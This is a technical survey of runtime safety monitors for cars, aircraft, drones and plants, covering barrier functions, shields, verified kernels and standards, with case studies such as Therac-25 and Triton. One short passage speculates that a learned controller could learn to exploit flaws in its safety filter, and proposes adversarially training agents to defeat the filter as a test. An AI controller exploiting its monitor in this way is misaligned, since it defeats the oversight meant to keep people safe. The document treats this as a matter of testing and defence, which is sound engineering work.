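Engineers can avoid requiring commands the actuators cannot deliver by building h from a fallback that respects the actuator limits. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called the backup control barrier function. The software simulates the fallback from the current state and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside a terminal set. The actuators still receive the solution of a quadratic program, and the fallback only determines which commands that program can output.

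As with other simulated checks, the software tests only a limited number of moments along the path. It also has to calculate how a small change in the present state would shift the whole path, which takes a lot of computation for machines with many state variables.

Kim and colleagues describe a further drawback, which they call "safety evaluation on backup". The filter evaluates a state by what the fallback could do, so it may intervene even when the primary controller would have stayed safe. For example, if a car is heading for a wall and its fallback can only brake in a straight line, the filter slows the car even if the primary controller is about to turn away.

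Kim and colleagues compare two switching designs that face the same problem. Model predictive shielding works like the simulation check described earlier, and always plans for the fallback to take over at the next check. Gatekeeper also tests later handovers and commits to the latest safe one, so it could let the car complete most of its turn and plan to brake afterwards. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the primary controller in charge in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in more. But to plan a late handover, gatekeeper has to predict what the primary controller will do until then, which is easier if that controller is a program than if it is a person.

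### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans a whole sequence of commands in each cycle. It looks for a sequence that starts as close as possible to the primary controller's command and ends somewhere safe:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖² over u₀, u₁, …, u_N−1

subject to x₀ = x and xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ), with xᵢ in C and uᵢ in U at every step, and x_N in the terminal set

F is the model's prediction of the next state, N is the number of steps in the plan, and C is the constraint set. The filter sends only u₀ to the actuators and plans again in the next cycle. If the model is exact, a plan always exists, because the filter can reuse the rest of the previous plan. Black-box Simplex does the same, but it can only accept or reject the primary controller's command, while the filter can adjust it.

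Engineers work out the terminal set and the likely size of the model's errors in advance, and the computer solves the planning problem during operation. The terminal set can be small, such as only the states in which the car is stopped, because the car doesn't have to reach it until the end of the plan. But the plan has to be long enough for the car to get there. If the car can brake at no more than 6 m/s² and the plan covers two seconds, the filter can never let the car exceed 12 m/s, even on an empty road. At 20 m/s, the plan would have to cover at least 3.3 seconds.

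In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed such a filter for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. This is dangerous on a real machine, and most learning algorithms have no direct way to respect limits on states and commands. With the filter in place, any such algorithm can send any command. The filter plans with a model derived from data and allows for uncertainty that varies with the state and the command.

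The weak point is the argument that a plan always exists. If a gust or a small modelling error moves the machine to a state that the old plan did not allow for, the planning problem may have no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge this weakness in *Predictive control barrier functions* and add a second planning problem for such cases, which they demonstrate on numerical examples. The second problem penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and it guides the system back towards states where the original filter works. The system may still violate constraints on the way back.

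### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Barrier functions depend on someone finding a suitable h, and predictive filters depend on solving a large problem in every cycle. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids both difficulties by doing most of the work before the system runs. Wang and colleagues start with a function l(x) that measures how far a state is from breaking a rule, and that becomes negative once it has broken one. They then define the value of a state as

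V(x) = the largest possible value, over all sequences of commands, of the smallest l along the resulting path

V is the closest the system would come to a violation if it used the best possible commands from now on. For the car, l is the distance to the wall and the best commands are full braking, so V is the distance left after the car stops, d − v²/2b. This is the same function as h above. For more complicated machines, there may be no known formula for V, and a computer has to solve a differential equation for it numerically.

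The states where V is at least zero form the viability kernel. The fallback is the command that raises V fastest. At runtime, the filter only has to look up V and its gradient in a stored table.

The table's size is also the main limitation. With 100 values for each state variable, the table for the two-variable car has 10,000 entries. A five-variable model needs 10 billion, and an eight-variable model needs 10 quadrillion. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend numerical reachability for systems with few state variables and known equations. For larger systems, they discuss splitting the problem into parts, simplifying the model, or training a neural network to approximate V. A network can handle many more variables, but if it overestimates V in some region, the filter will treat dangerous states there as safe.

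A filter that never let V fall would be too cautious for the same reason as a barrier function that never let h fall. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that designers usually respond by activating the filter only near the boundary, which brings back the abrupt switch. A newer version, the control barrier-value function, includes a gain in the calculation of V, so the filter can let V fall at a controlled rate and correct commands gradually.

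### Shields for discrete choices

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, so there may be no safer command near the one chosen. A shield removes the unsafe actions from the list. Researchers developed shields largely for reinforcement learning, where the learning program, called an agent, would otherwise have to try a dangerous action to discover that it is dangerous. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists "none intrinsic" as the safety guarantee of reinforcement learning without a model of the system.

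In one example, a tank holds ten units of water and must not overflow. The level rises by one or two units per step while the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by one while it is closed. A command to the valve takes effect one step late. If the valve is open at level 9, the tank may overflow at the next step whatever the agent does, so the shield must prevent the agent from reaching that state. If the valve is open at level 7, keeping it open could lead to level 9 with the valve still open, so the shield allows only the command to close it.

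The general method works backwards in the same way, treating the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings, as *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes. The computer marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the surroundings could force the system into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in unmarked states whatever the surroundings do. The computer does the marking in advance, so the shield only needs to look up the allowed actions while the system runs.

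Some rules depend on what has already happened. A robot might be allowed into a storeroom only after it has passed a scanner, so its position alone does not show whether it is breaking the rule. An automaton, which has a finite number of states, can keep track of this history. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) combines such an automaton with a model of a moving machine. The automaton reports a violation once no possible future could satisfy the rule, but by then it is too late to act. The monitor therefore simulates the primary controller's planned commands and accepts them only if they lead to a state from which the fallback can obey the rule forever. If the monitor cannot find such a plan, it follows the last accepted one and then gives the fallback permanent control.

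Shields can act before or after the agent chooses. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which offer the agent only safe actions, from post-shields, which replace an unsafe choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows that removing unsafe actions beforehand is equivalent to giving the agent a new problem in which those actions do not exist. An ordinary learning algorithm can work on that problem.

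When every action carries some risk, a strict shield would block them all. Probabilistic shields block an action only if the chance of breaking the rule within a set number of steps exceeds a threshold. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* applies this idea when no model of the environment is available. Its method learns a model from recorded behaviour, builds a shield from it, and repeats the process as the agent gathers more data. This is meant to reduce violations during learning but cannot rule them out, because a model based on little data can miss dangers.

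Shields need a model with a manageable number of states. Ten variables with ten values each produce 10 billion combinations, and a continuous machine's state space must first be divided into discrete states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes much of the manual work for small grid worlds. In one of these, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and in another it has to avoid a pursuer. The software generates the model from the game's code, then blocks unsafe actions throughout training. In the pursuit game, the shield assumes the worst possible pursuit, so the agent can focus on its task. Because the model comes from the game itself, these tests provide little evidence of how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

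### Flight tests on a modified F-16

Few of these methods have been put through a demanding test on a large machine. One exception is Guardrails, a filter that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for research (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, they flew fourteen test scenarios over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary has a commercial interest in the result because he is the chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety software for robots.

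The aircraft must stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, remain on one side of a geofence (a virtual boundary in the air), and keep the load on the pilot within limits. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. The backup set contains the states in which the aircraft has completed this turn. The software simulates the turn from the current state and calculates h as for a backup control barrier function, with the backup set as the terminal set. If h is at least zero, the aircraft can turn away from that state without breaking any of these rules.

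Guardrails does not then solve a quadratic program. It mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

u_act = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_fallback, where λ = e^(−βh) when h is positive, and λ = 1 otherwise

The parameter λ is the fallback's share of control, and the positive constant β sets how quickly that share grows as the aircraft approaches a limit. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. On the boundary, λ is 1, so only the fallback's command reaches the aircraft. The safe set is forward invariant under the fallback, so the aircraft stays inside it if the model is right.

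Blending avoids calculating how the simulated path shifts with the state, which would be slow for an aircraft model with eight state variables. But λ depends only on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's command, so close to a limit the formula weakens a safe command as much as an unsafe one. A quadratic program would leave the safe command unchanged.

The pilots tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, with a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. In a geofence test, the filter turned the aircraft to fly along the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, and the filter, with λ near 1, prevented the aircraft from following them. Other tests combined the limits. In one ten-minute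 test, the pilot tried several times to break the geofence, the altitude floor and the load limits, and the aircraft did not cross the geofence or the floor.

Singletary and colleagues report success in all fourteen scenarios, although the measured load on the aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. In the first test, these limits were 0.2 and 4 g. Guardrails enforced the limits by capping the command, on the assumption that the aircraft's response would not overshoot it, but the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin or using a better model of the actuators.

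The filter had other shortcomings. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. A steeper blending function would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control near the limit. The filter also began to act well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the filter could not prevent because the model left out changes in airspeed and none of the safety rules covered them.

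### What the flights show about learned controllers

Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI, and their proof covers both because it holds for any sequence of commands. An AI pilot can fly VISTA, but a person flew it in all of these tests. The flights therefore support the parts of the argument that do not depend on who is flying. The software simulated the fallback quickly enough on board, the simplified model was good enough to keep the aircraft within its altitude and geofence limits, and the filter coped with commands to fly directly at those limits.

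A learned controller could stress the remaining parts in ways a pilot would not. It might reverse its commands many times a second, which would test the simplified actuator model much harder than a steady pull on the stick. It might reach unusual attitudes, while the fallback assumes the aircraft is upright. If it trained with the filter in place and earned rewards for flying close to the limits, it could learn to exploit errors in the model, even if no one intended it to.

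The pilot also provided extra protection, and ended one test by disengaging the filter and taking over. An aircraft without a crew might not have that option. Fourteen successes are a small sample. Even if the scenarios had been drawn at random from the situations the aircraft would meet in service, the failure rate could be as high as about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A more informative test for learned controllers would be to train an agent in simulation to defeat the filter, then fly its most successful attacks on the real aircraft.

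## What has to be trusted, and how it is protected

Guardrails kept the X-62A above its altitude floor whatever the pilot commanded, but it could not have done so if the altimeter had stuck or the computer had stopped. Every monitor depends on parts like these. The table lists the trusted base for the car approaching a wall and, for each part, one failure that would void the guarantee.

| Part | A failure that voids the guarantee |
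|---|---|
| Monitor | A coding error makes it accept a command after which the car can no longer stop. |
| Switch | It sticks on the primary controller, so the fallback's command never reaches the brakes. |
| Fallback controller | An error that testing missed makes it release the brakes for a moment. |
| State estimator | It smooths the readings too heavily and reports 18 m/s when the car is doing 20. |
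| Sensors | The distance sensor freezes at 60 metres. |
| Actuators | Worn brakes slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 6, so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 33.3. |
| Clock | It runs slow, so the monitor checks less often than the switching distance allows for. |
| Processor | A stray particle flips a bit in the stored braking rate. |
| Power supply | A voltage drop stops the monitor and the fallback at the same moment. |
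| Model of the car | The road is icy, and the tyres cannot deliver the braking that the model predicts. |

Sha names three conditions engineers must verify. Protection means faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the fallback or the software that supervises it. Timeliness means the verified parts run within their time limits. Fault tolerance means the fallback works correctly despite every fault in a stated fault model, the list of faults the engineers designed for.

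### Protection from the primary controller

An unverified program that shares a computer with the monitor can do damage without sending the monitor a bad command. It might overwrite the memory that holds the switching distance, or reach the brakes by a route the monitor does not watch. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes the corresponding requirements in computer security. Isolation keeps the program from altering the monitor, and complete mediation makes every relevant action pass through the monitor.

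Complete mediation is difficult to achieve. Schneider gives the example of a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. There may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and a monitor that misses one does not enforce the rule. On a vehicle, the monitor might miss a diagnostic port that can control the actuators directly.

The most thorough form of isolation is a separate device. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) describes one in American traffic lights, where a controller's source code can exceed 10 megabytes. This hardware device, the malfunction management unit, monitors the controller's outputs and forces the lights into a flashing mode if it detects conflicting signals. Because it works at the level of the lights themselves, it also catches a short circuit that turns on a conflicting signal when the controller's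 commands are correct.

But the unit has less information about the intersection than the controller does. It requires the same minimum delay at every intersection, 2.6 seconds between one green light and a conflicting one. A traffic engineer might specify four seconds of yellow and two seconds with all conflicting lights red at a particular intersection. If a software error cut that total from six seconds to five, the timing would still pass the unit's check.

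Ammann therefore proposes a small safety kernel inside the controller, with access to the full timing settings. The kernel can block a bad change before the lights show it, and it can record the cause as a software error. It cannot detect the short circuit, so he would keep the external unit as well.

Within a single machine, engineers can put the trusted parts on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they configure for one task. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) explains that hardware helps because a fault-tolerant program, even a formally verified one, is still exposed to errors in the operating system, the supporting software and the processor beneath it. Sha describes generating the circuits directly from a verified specification, which protects the fallback from operating-system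 faults. The chip still relies on the same sensors and actuators as the primary controller, and often on the same power supply. The tools that generate the circuits must also be trusted.

Many products have to run everything on one processor. A hypervisor divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own memory. A separation kernel divides the computer in a similar way but does little else. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, argued for this minimal approach because the security kernels of the time performed every trusted function and tended to be large, complex and unstructured. His design has three layers, and the lowest only keeps the programs' domains apart.

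Virtual machines on one processor still share its clock and power supply, and a hardware fault can affect all of them. They also compete for the cache and the memory bus, so a busy primary controller in one virtual machine can slow the monitor in another, even if it cannot write to the monitor's memory.

### The cost of a verified kernel

Software that isolates the monitor becomes part of the trusted base, and more code usually means more bugs. Heiser (2026) notes that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, even ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 30,000 bugs, and a single bug in the wrong place could give the primary controller access to the monitor.

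The best-known alternative is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system core reduced to a few essential functions. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it. The group proved mathematically that 7,500 of the lines of C behave as their specification requires. A computer checked the proof, which ran to 200,000 lines. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly twelve went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest into developing tools and methods.

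That proof left out the assembly and boot code, and it would not have caught an error introduced by the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the group has since extended the proofs to the compiled machine code on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, and has verified upper limits on how long the kernel's operations take on an ARM11 processor. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the proofs had grown to more than a million lines by 2022.

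Not every seL4 installation has all of these guarantees. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, some properties are unavailable on some platforms and configurations. Release 17.0.0, announced in the Foundation's *seL4 News*, fixed problems in unverified configurations. The developers also audited code that is part of verified configurations but outside the scope of the proofs. A team building a monitor therefore has to check which proofs apply to its exact processor and settings. Those proofs also assume that the processor works correctly.

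### What an isolated monitor can enforce

In *Kernels for Safety?* (1989), Rushby asked whether a small kernel could guarantee safety the way security kernels guarantee security. He concluded that it can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it must not do. Wika and Knight apply the same idea in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*. Their kernel enforces safety policies independently of the application programs, so engineers can verify a small kernel instead of a large application.

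Ammann sets out two conditions for Rushby's guarantee. The safety rule must refer only to things that the kernel controls, and nothing that happens outside the kernel may be able to break it. Rushby expresses the second condition as

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

Here op* is the set of all sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel, and P(α) means that the safety rule holds after the sequence α. In the traffic-light controller, a kernel can guarantee that the software never commands two conflicting greens, but it cannot prevent a short circuit from lighting both lamps.

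Schneider proved a more general limit on monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on comparing possible runs, such as a ban on all leaks of information from one variable to another. It must also halt a run that is breaking the rule now, even if later steps might have corrected the violation, because the program could stop before reaching them. Finally, it can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

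Rules that meet these requirements are called safety properties, and they state that something bad never happens. A rule that something good must eventually happen is not a safety property, which is why Phan and colleagues gave their rover a deadline.

A monitor may be able to check a deadline but not enforce it. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program.

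In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. However, it cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units, because a tick of the clock breaks that rule and the monitor cannot prevent the tick.

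Halting the software does not stop a moving car, just as it does not stop the clock, so a monitor for a physical system needs a fallback that issues its own commands.

Safety monitors are also harder to combine in physical systems. Several of Schneider's monitors that can each halt a program will together enforce all their rules, but several fallbacks on one aircraft may not, because their manoeuvres can conflict.

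### Running on time

A correct braking command is useless if it arrives after the car has passed its switching distance. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) shows how software errors can delay commands and how to protect against this.

Control software consists of tasks that repeat at fixed intervals. A common method, rate-monotonic scheduling, gives priority to the tasks that repeat most often. A standard result guarantees that every task finishes before its next turn if

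C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 0.69

where Cᵢ is the longest time that task i can need and Tᵢ is the interval between its turns. Suppose the primary controller needs 4 milliseconds in every 20, the monitor 10 in every 50 and a data logger 20 in every 100. Each uses a fifth of the processor's time, for a total of 0.6, so all three will always finish on time.

The guarantee fails if a task takes longer than its stated maximum. If the primary controller enters an endless loop, the monitor never runs, because it is scheduled less often and has lower priority. The usual protection is a time budget. The operating system pauses the primary controller after 4 milliseconds and lets it continue at its next turn, so the monitor runs as planned.

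Pausing a controller makes its command late. De Niza and colleagues solve this with a small verified routine that runs just before the deadline and sends a simple safe command, such as an order to hover. They reserve time for the routine within the task's budget. This design can meet a deadline, unlike a monitor that can only halt a program, because the routine supplies the missing command. It still depends on the clock and the operating system to start the routine on time. The original command may arrive later, based on old sensor data, so designers have to decide in advance whether to use it.

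De Niza and colleagues tested the design on a small drone in a laboratory, where six cameras tracked its position. A person flew it with a game controller, and a monitor checked that each command would keep it inside a virtual fence. The monitor itself was the slow component in this experiment. It used Z3, a general-purpose program for solving logical formulas, and the team never found a guaranteed limit on its running time. When a check took too long, the routine made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence. The experiment shows that a monitor can need this protection, but De Niza and colleagues don't report the number of flights or interventions, so we can't tell how reliably the protection works.

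A watchdog timer is a simpler defence against frozen software. It is a hardware counter that the software must keep resetting, perhaps every 50 milliseconds. If the counter runs out, the watchdog restarts the computer or hands control to a fallback. It does not catch a program that keeps resetting the counter while sending bad commands. It also needs its own clock, because the failure of a shared clock would stop both the computer and the watchdog. Restarting can be dangerous in a moving vehicle. A car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres during a two-second restart, so its watchdog should instead hand control to a fallback on another processor.

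### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A monitor can be well isolated and always on time but still check the wrong condition. ModelPlex, a method for generating monitors, addresses this by deriving the condition from a safety proof. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to systems with imperfect sensors and actuators.

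Engineers begin with a model, α, that combines the controller's permitted choices with the equations of motion. They then prove a statement of the form

A → [α*]S

This means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety rule S holds however many times the model's control cycle repeats. Like the Simplex proof, the proof is by induction, using a condition J that holds at the start, still holds after every cycle and implies S.

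The proof covers only the model, so the monitor checks whether the real system is behaving like it. For each measurement, the monitor determines whether any run of the model could have led to it from the previous one. For example, if the model contains the equation dx/dt = x² + x, a value of 2 can only grow, so a next reading of 3 is consistent with the model but a reading of 1 is not. Before the system runs, ModelPlex turns this check into a formula that the monitor can evaluate with ordinary arithmetic, and proves that the formula is correct.

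A mismatch can come from the controller or from the physical system. If the controller issues a command that the model does not permit, the monitor can discard it before it reaches the actuators. Mitsch and Platzer prove that substituting the fallback's command then preserves J.

If the physical system departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only from the effects. Their theorem for this case establishes that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over when the departure began. On an icy road, the monitor would detect that the car was slowing too little only after the car had used up some of its stopping distance.

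Engineers can reduce this risk by including limited disturbances in the model. They might assume that a request for 6 m/s² of braking produces anything from 5 to 7, and prove the system safe for the whole range. The monitor then only has to detect disturbances outside that range.

### NASA's verification framework

Mitsch and Platzer's method needs a model of the controller's permitted choices. A group at NASA's Langley Research Center leaves the primary controller almost entirely unspecified. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, prove the general Simplex argument once in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. To apply it to a particular aircraft, engineers define the safety rule, the switching check and a handover condition from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. They then prove three things:

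- The aircraft starts in a state that obeys the safety rule and meets either the switching check or the handover condition.
- Whenever the primary controller runs under the monitor from a safe state, the aircraft stays safe and still meets one of those two conditions.
- From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

The framework assumes that the monitor takes readings at most τ seconds apart. In one example, an aircraft must stay inside a circular area. The primary controller flies it in an inner circle, and a surrounding ring gives the fallback room to turn back. Slagel and colleagues set the width of the ring at

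τ√(Vx² + Vy²) + 2R

Vx and Vy are the highest speeds in the two horizontal directions, and R is the largest turning radius. The first term is the distance the aircraft could fly before the monitor detected that it had left the inner circle. If both speeds are 20 m/s and the aircraft turns at 0.5 radians per second, R is about 57 metres. The ring must then be 127 metres wide if the monitor checks every half second and 170 metres if it checks every two seconds.

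The proof still requires the primary controller to stay within the speed limits. If it could fly the aircraft faster, the ring might be too narrow, so whatever enforces those limits is also part of the trusted base.

In another example, one drone follows another. Both fly at between 10 and 20 m/s, the follower can slow down at 5 m/s², the monitor checks once a second, and the gap must stay above 10 metres. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before the next check and by another 10 while the follower slows from 20 to 10 m/s. The monitor must therefore switch while the gap is still at least 30 metres.

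The formula printed in the paper gives 17.5 metres. At that distance, the gap could shrink to 7.5 metres before the monitor checked again. The machine-checked proofs are in a separate public library, so the error may be only a misprint. But an engineer who copied the printed formula into flight software would build an unsafe monitor. Mitsch and Platzer point to a tool, VeriPhy, that avoids hand copying by producing verified machine code for the monitor.

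### Assurance levels for each part

Safety standards let developers concentrate their effort on the trusted parts. Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, has levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Tests must execute every statement at Level C, and at Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. In Sha's example of a flight control system, which uses the older edition, DO-178B, the guidance software is at Level C and the autopilot it steers is at Level A.

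ASTM F3269 applies this approach to runtime assurance in aircraft. Its 2021 edition allows a complex function to have less assurance than the hazard would normally require, if a monitor, a switch and a recovery function that have the required assurance keep the aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The 2018 edition allows engineers to divide one requirement between two parts, which is called decomposition. They can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, into one at C and one at A, or into one at D and one at QM (ordinary quality management). Designs with a monitor typically use the last split, with the monitor at D and the primary controller at QM.

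Decomposition is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent, so engineers must look for common-cause failures, such as a shared power supply or software library. Decomposition also leaves the vehicle's targets for random hardware failures unchanged, so a monitor can greatly reduce the work on the primary controller's software but does not permit less reliable hardware. An assurance level describes how carefully a team developed a part, not its measured failure rate.

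### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose makers removed hardware protection and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993.

The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The essential safety rule was never to fire the strong beam unless the target was in position. Ammann cites the accidents as evidence that serious violations happen even when the safety rule is simple and well understood.

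An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to enforce such rules. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left most of them out of the Therac-25, so the software that controlled the machine also checked its safety. In the last accident, the software skipped its check of the turntable because a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner report that a related software error also existed in the Therac-20, where it only blew fuses because the hardware prevented an overdose.

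The design did not meet Sha's protection condition, because one program could both cause the danger and disable the check. The fault model was also incomplete, since the manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis covered computer hardware failures but apparently excluded software errors. After the accidents, the manufacturer added independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

### Triton

A fault model can also omit deliberate attacks. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, write that people considered industrial control systems invulnerable to software attacks until the Stuxnet worm was discovered. They propose a version of Simplex designed for security as well as safety. An ordinary Simplex monitor protects against an attacker who controls the primary controller, but not against one who changes the monitor.

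In 2017, attackers targeted the trusted base directly by installing malware, now called Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were part of a safety instrumented system, designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. According to a United States indictment made public in 2022, the attackers designed the malware to disable the safety system while it appeared to work normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. The security company FireEye reported in December 2017 that a shutdown had prompted the owner to investigate.

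The safety controllers were separate from the ordinary control system and had redundant processors that compared their results. These measures protect against accidental faults. But engineers could reprogram the controllers over a network, so an attacker with the engineers' access could change the safety logic on every redundant processor. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but the switch had been left in the position that allowed it, which the manufacturer advised using only during planned changes.

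## How a monitor can check what the system sees

In the earlier examples, a sensor gave the car its distance to the wall. On a real road, software has to work out distances to obstacles from camera images and other readings, usually with a neural network. If the network misses a stationary lorry, the monitor's stopping formula is still correct, but it is applied to a road that appears empty. The monitor then lets the car accelerate instead of switching to the verified fallback, which would brake.

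Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021) that Simplex provides a simple counterpart for the controller but not for perception, the software that interprets sensor readings. Perception therefore stays in the trusted base, so engineers would have to verify it. But they have no clear specification to verify it against, because developers use machine learning for perception when they cannot write down what the program should do. The networks are also too large for existing proof tools.

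*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes for which investigators had published reports. In three, the car's software did not detect a lorry or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The review describes the software's behaviour, which did not necessarily cause each crash.

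### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor a simpler perception system of its own but rejected the idea. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk, so it has few false alarms. A sensitive monitor prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions, so it has few missed detections.

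They argue that a conventional monitor cannot be sensitive, tolerant and verifiable on the road, because only sophisticated perception can avoid both missing dangers and intervening needlessly. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is not sensitive because it may act too late to prevent a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

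Their main example is a monitor that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Snowflakes reflect some of the pulses, so the scan contains many points close to the car. A simple monitor might brake when the share of points within the stopping distance exceeds a threshold. Jackson and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10 and 90 per cent, and write that the low one would miss a motorcycle and the high one would make the car brake for snow.

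The second half of this is backwards, since a higher threshold makes braking rarer. At 10 per cent, heavy snow could stop the car on an empty road, and the monitor would still miss a motorcycle that blocked 8 per cent of the beams. At 90 per cent, it would not brake for most snow, but it would also not brake for a lorry that blocked 80 per cent of the beams. The conclusion still holds for this monitor, because it only counts points and so cannot distinguish scattered flakes from a solid object.

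A slightly better monitor could distinguish snow from obstacles without a snow filter. It would discard every nearby point, whether from snow or a lorry, and examine the holes left in the scan. Snowflakes leave small, scattered holes, so the monitor would brake only for a hole large enough to hide an obstacle such as a motorcycle. This takes little code, so the snow example does not establish a general conflict, and Jackson and colleagues offer no proof of one. Their argument is stronger for cameras, where finding a lane or a pedestrian usually requires a neural network.

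### Certified control

Their own design, certified control, makes the main controller prove to the monitor that its command is safe. It relies on the same principle as Sha's sorting example, that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. It works in four steps:

1. The sensor signs its readings with a code that the monitor can check and the controller cannot forge.
2. The controller interprets the readings by any method, including neural networks, and chooses an action.
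3. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the action, a selection of signed readings that show it to be safe, and any interpretation the monitor needs, such as the position of the lane lines.
4. The monitor checks the signatures and the evidence. If either check fails, it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

In the snow example, the action is to continue straight ahead. The controller removes points that have unusually few neighbours, since these are probably snowflakes, and arranges the rest in horizontal rows. The monitor projects the points onto an upright plane at the stopping distance. If that distance is 42 metres, a point 84 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right becomes a point 1 metre to the right. The monitor then makes three checks:

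- Distance: no point is closer than the stopping distance.
- Spread: the rows reach both edges of the lane, and extend from the bottom to the top of the space the car needs.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points in a row, and between neighbouring rows, stay below set limits, and every point lies close to the height of its row.

A reflection from a distant point shows that nothing blocked the beam on the way there. An obstacle within the stopping distance that was wider and taller than the gaps between beams would block at least one beam, and that beam's reading would fail the distance check. If the controller left the reading out, the remaining readings would be too sparse there to pass the density check.

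The proof uses a lemma about points on a line. If neighbouring points are at most δ apart, and the first and last are within δ of the ends, then every segment longer than δ contains at least one of the points. Jackson and colleagues proved the lemma by hand and used Z3, the logic solver from the drone experiment, to check it for 3 to 99 points.

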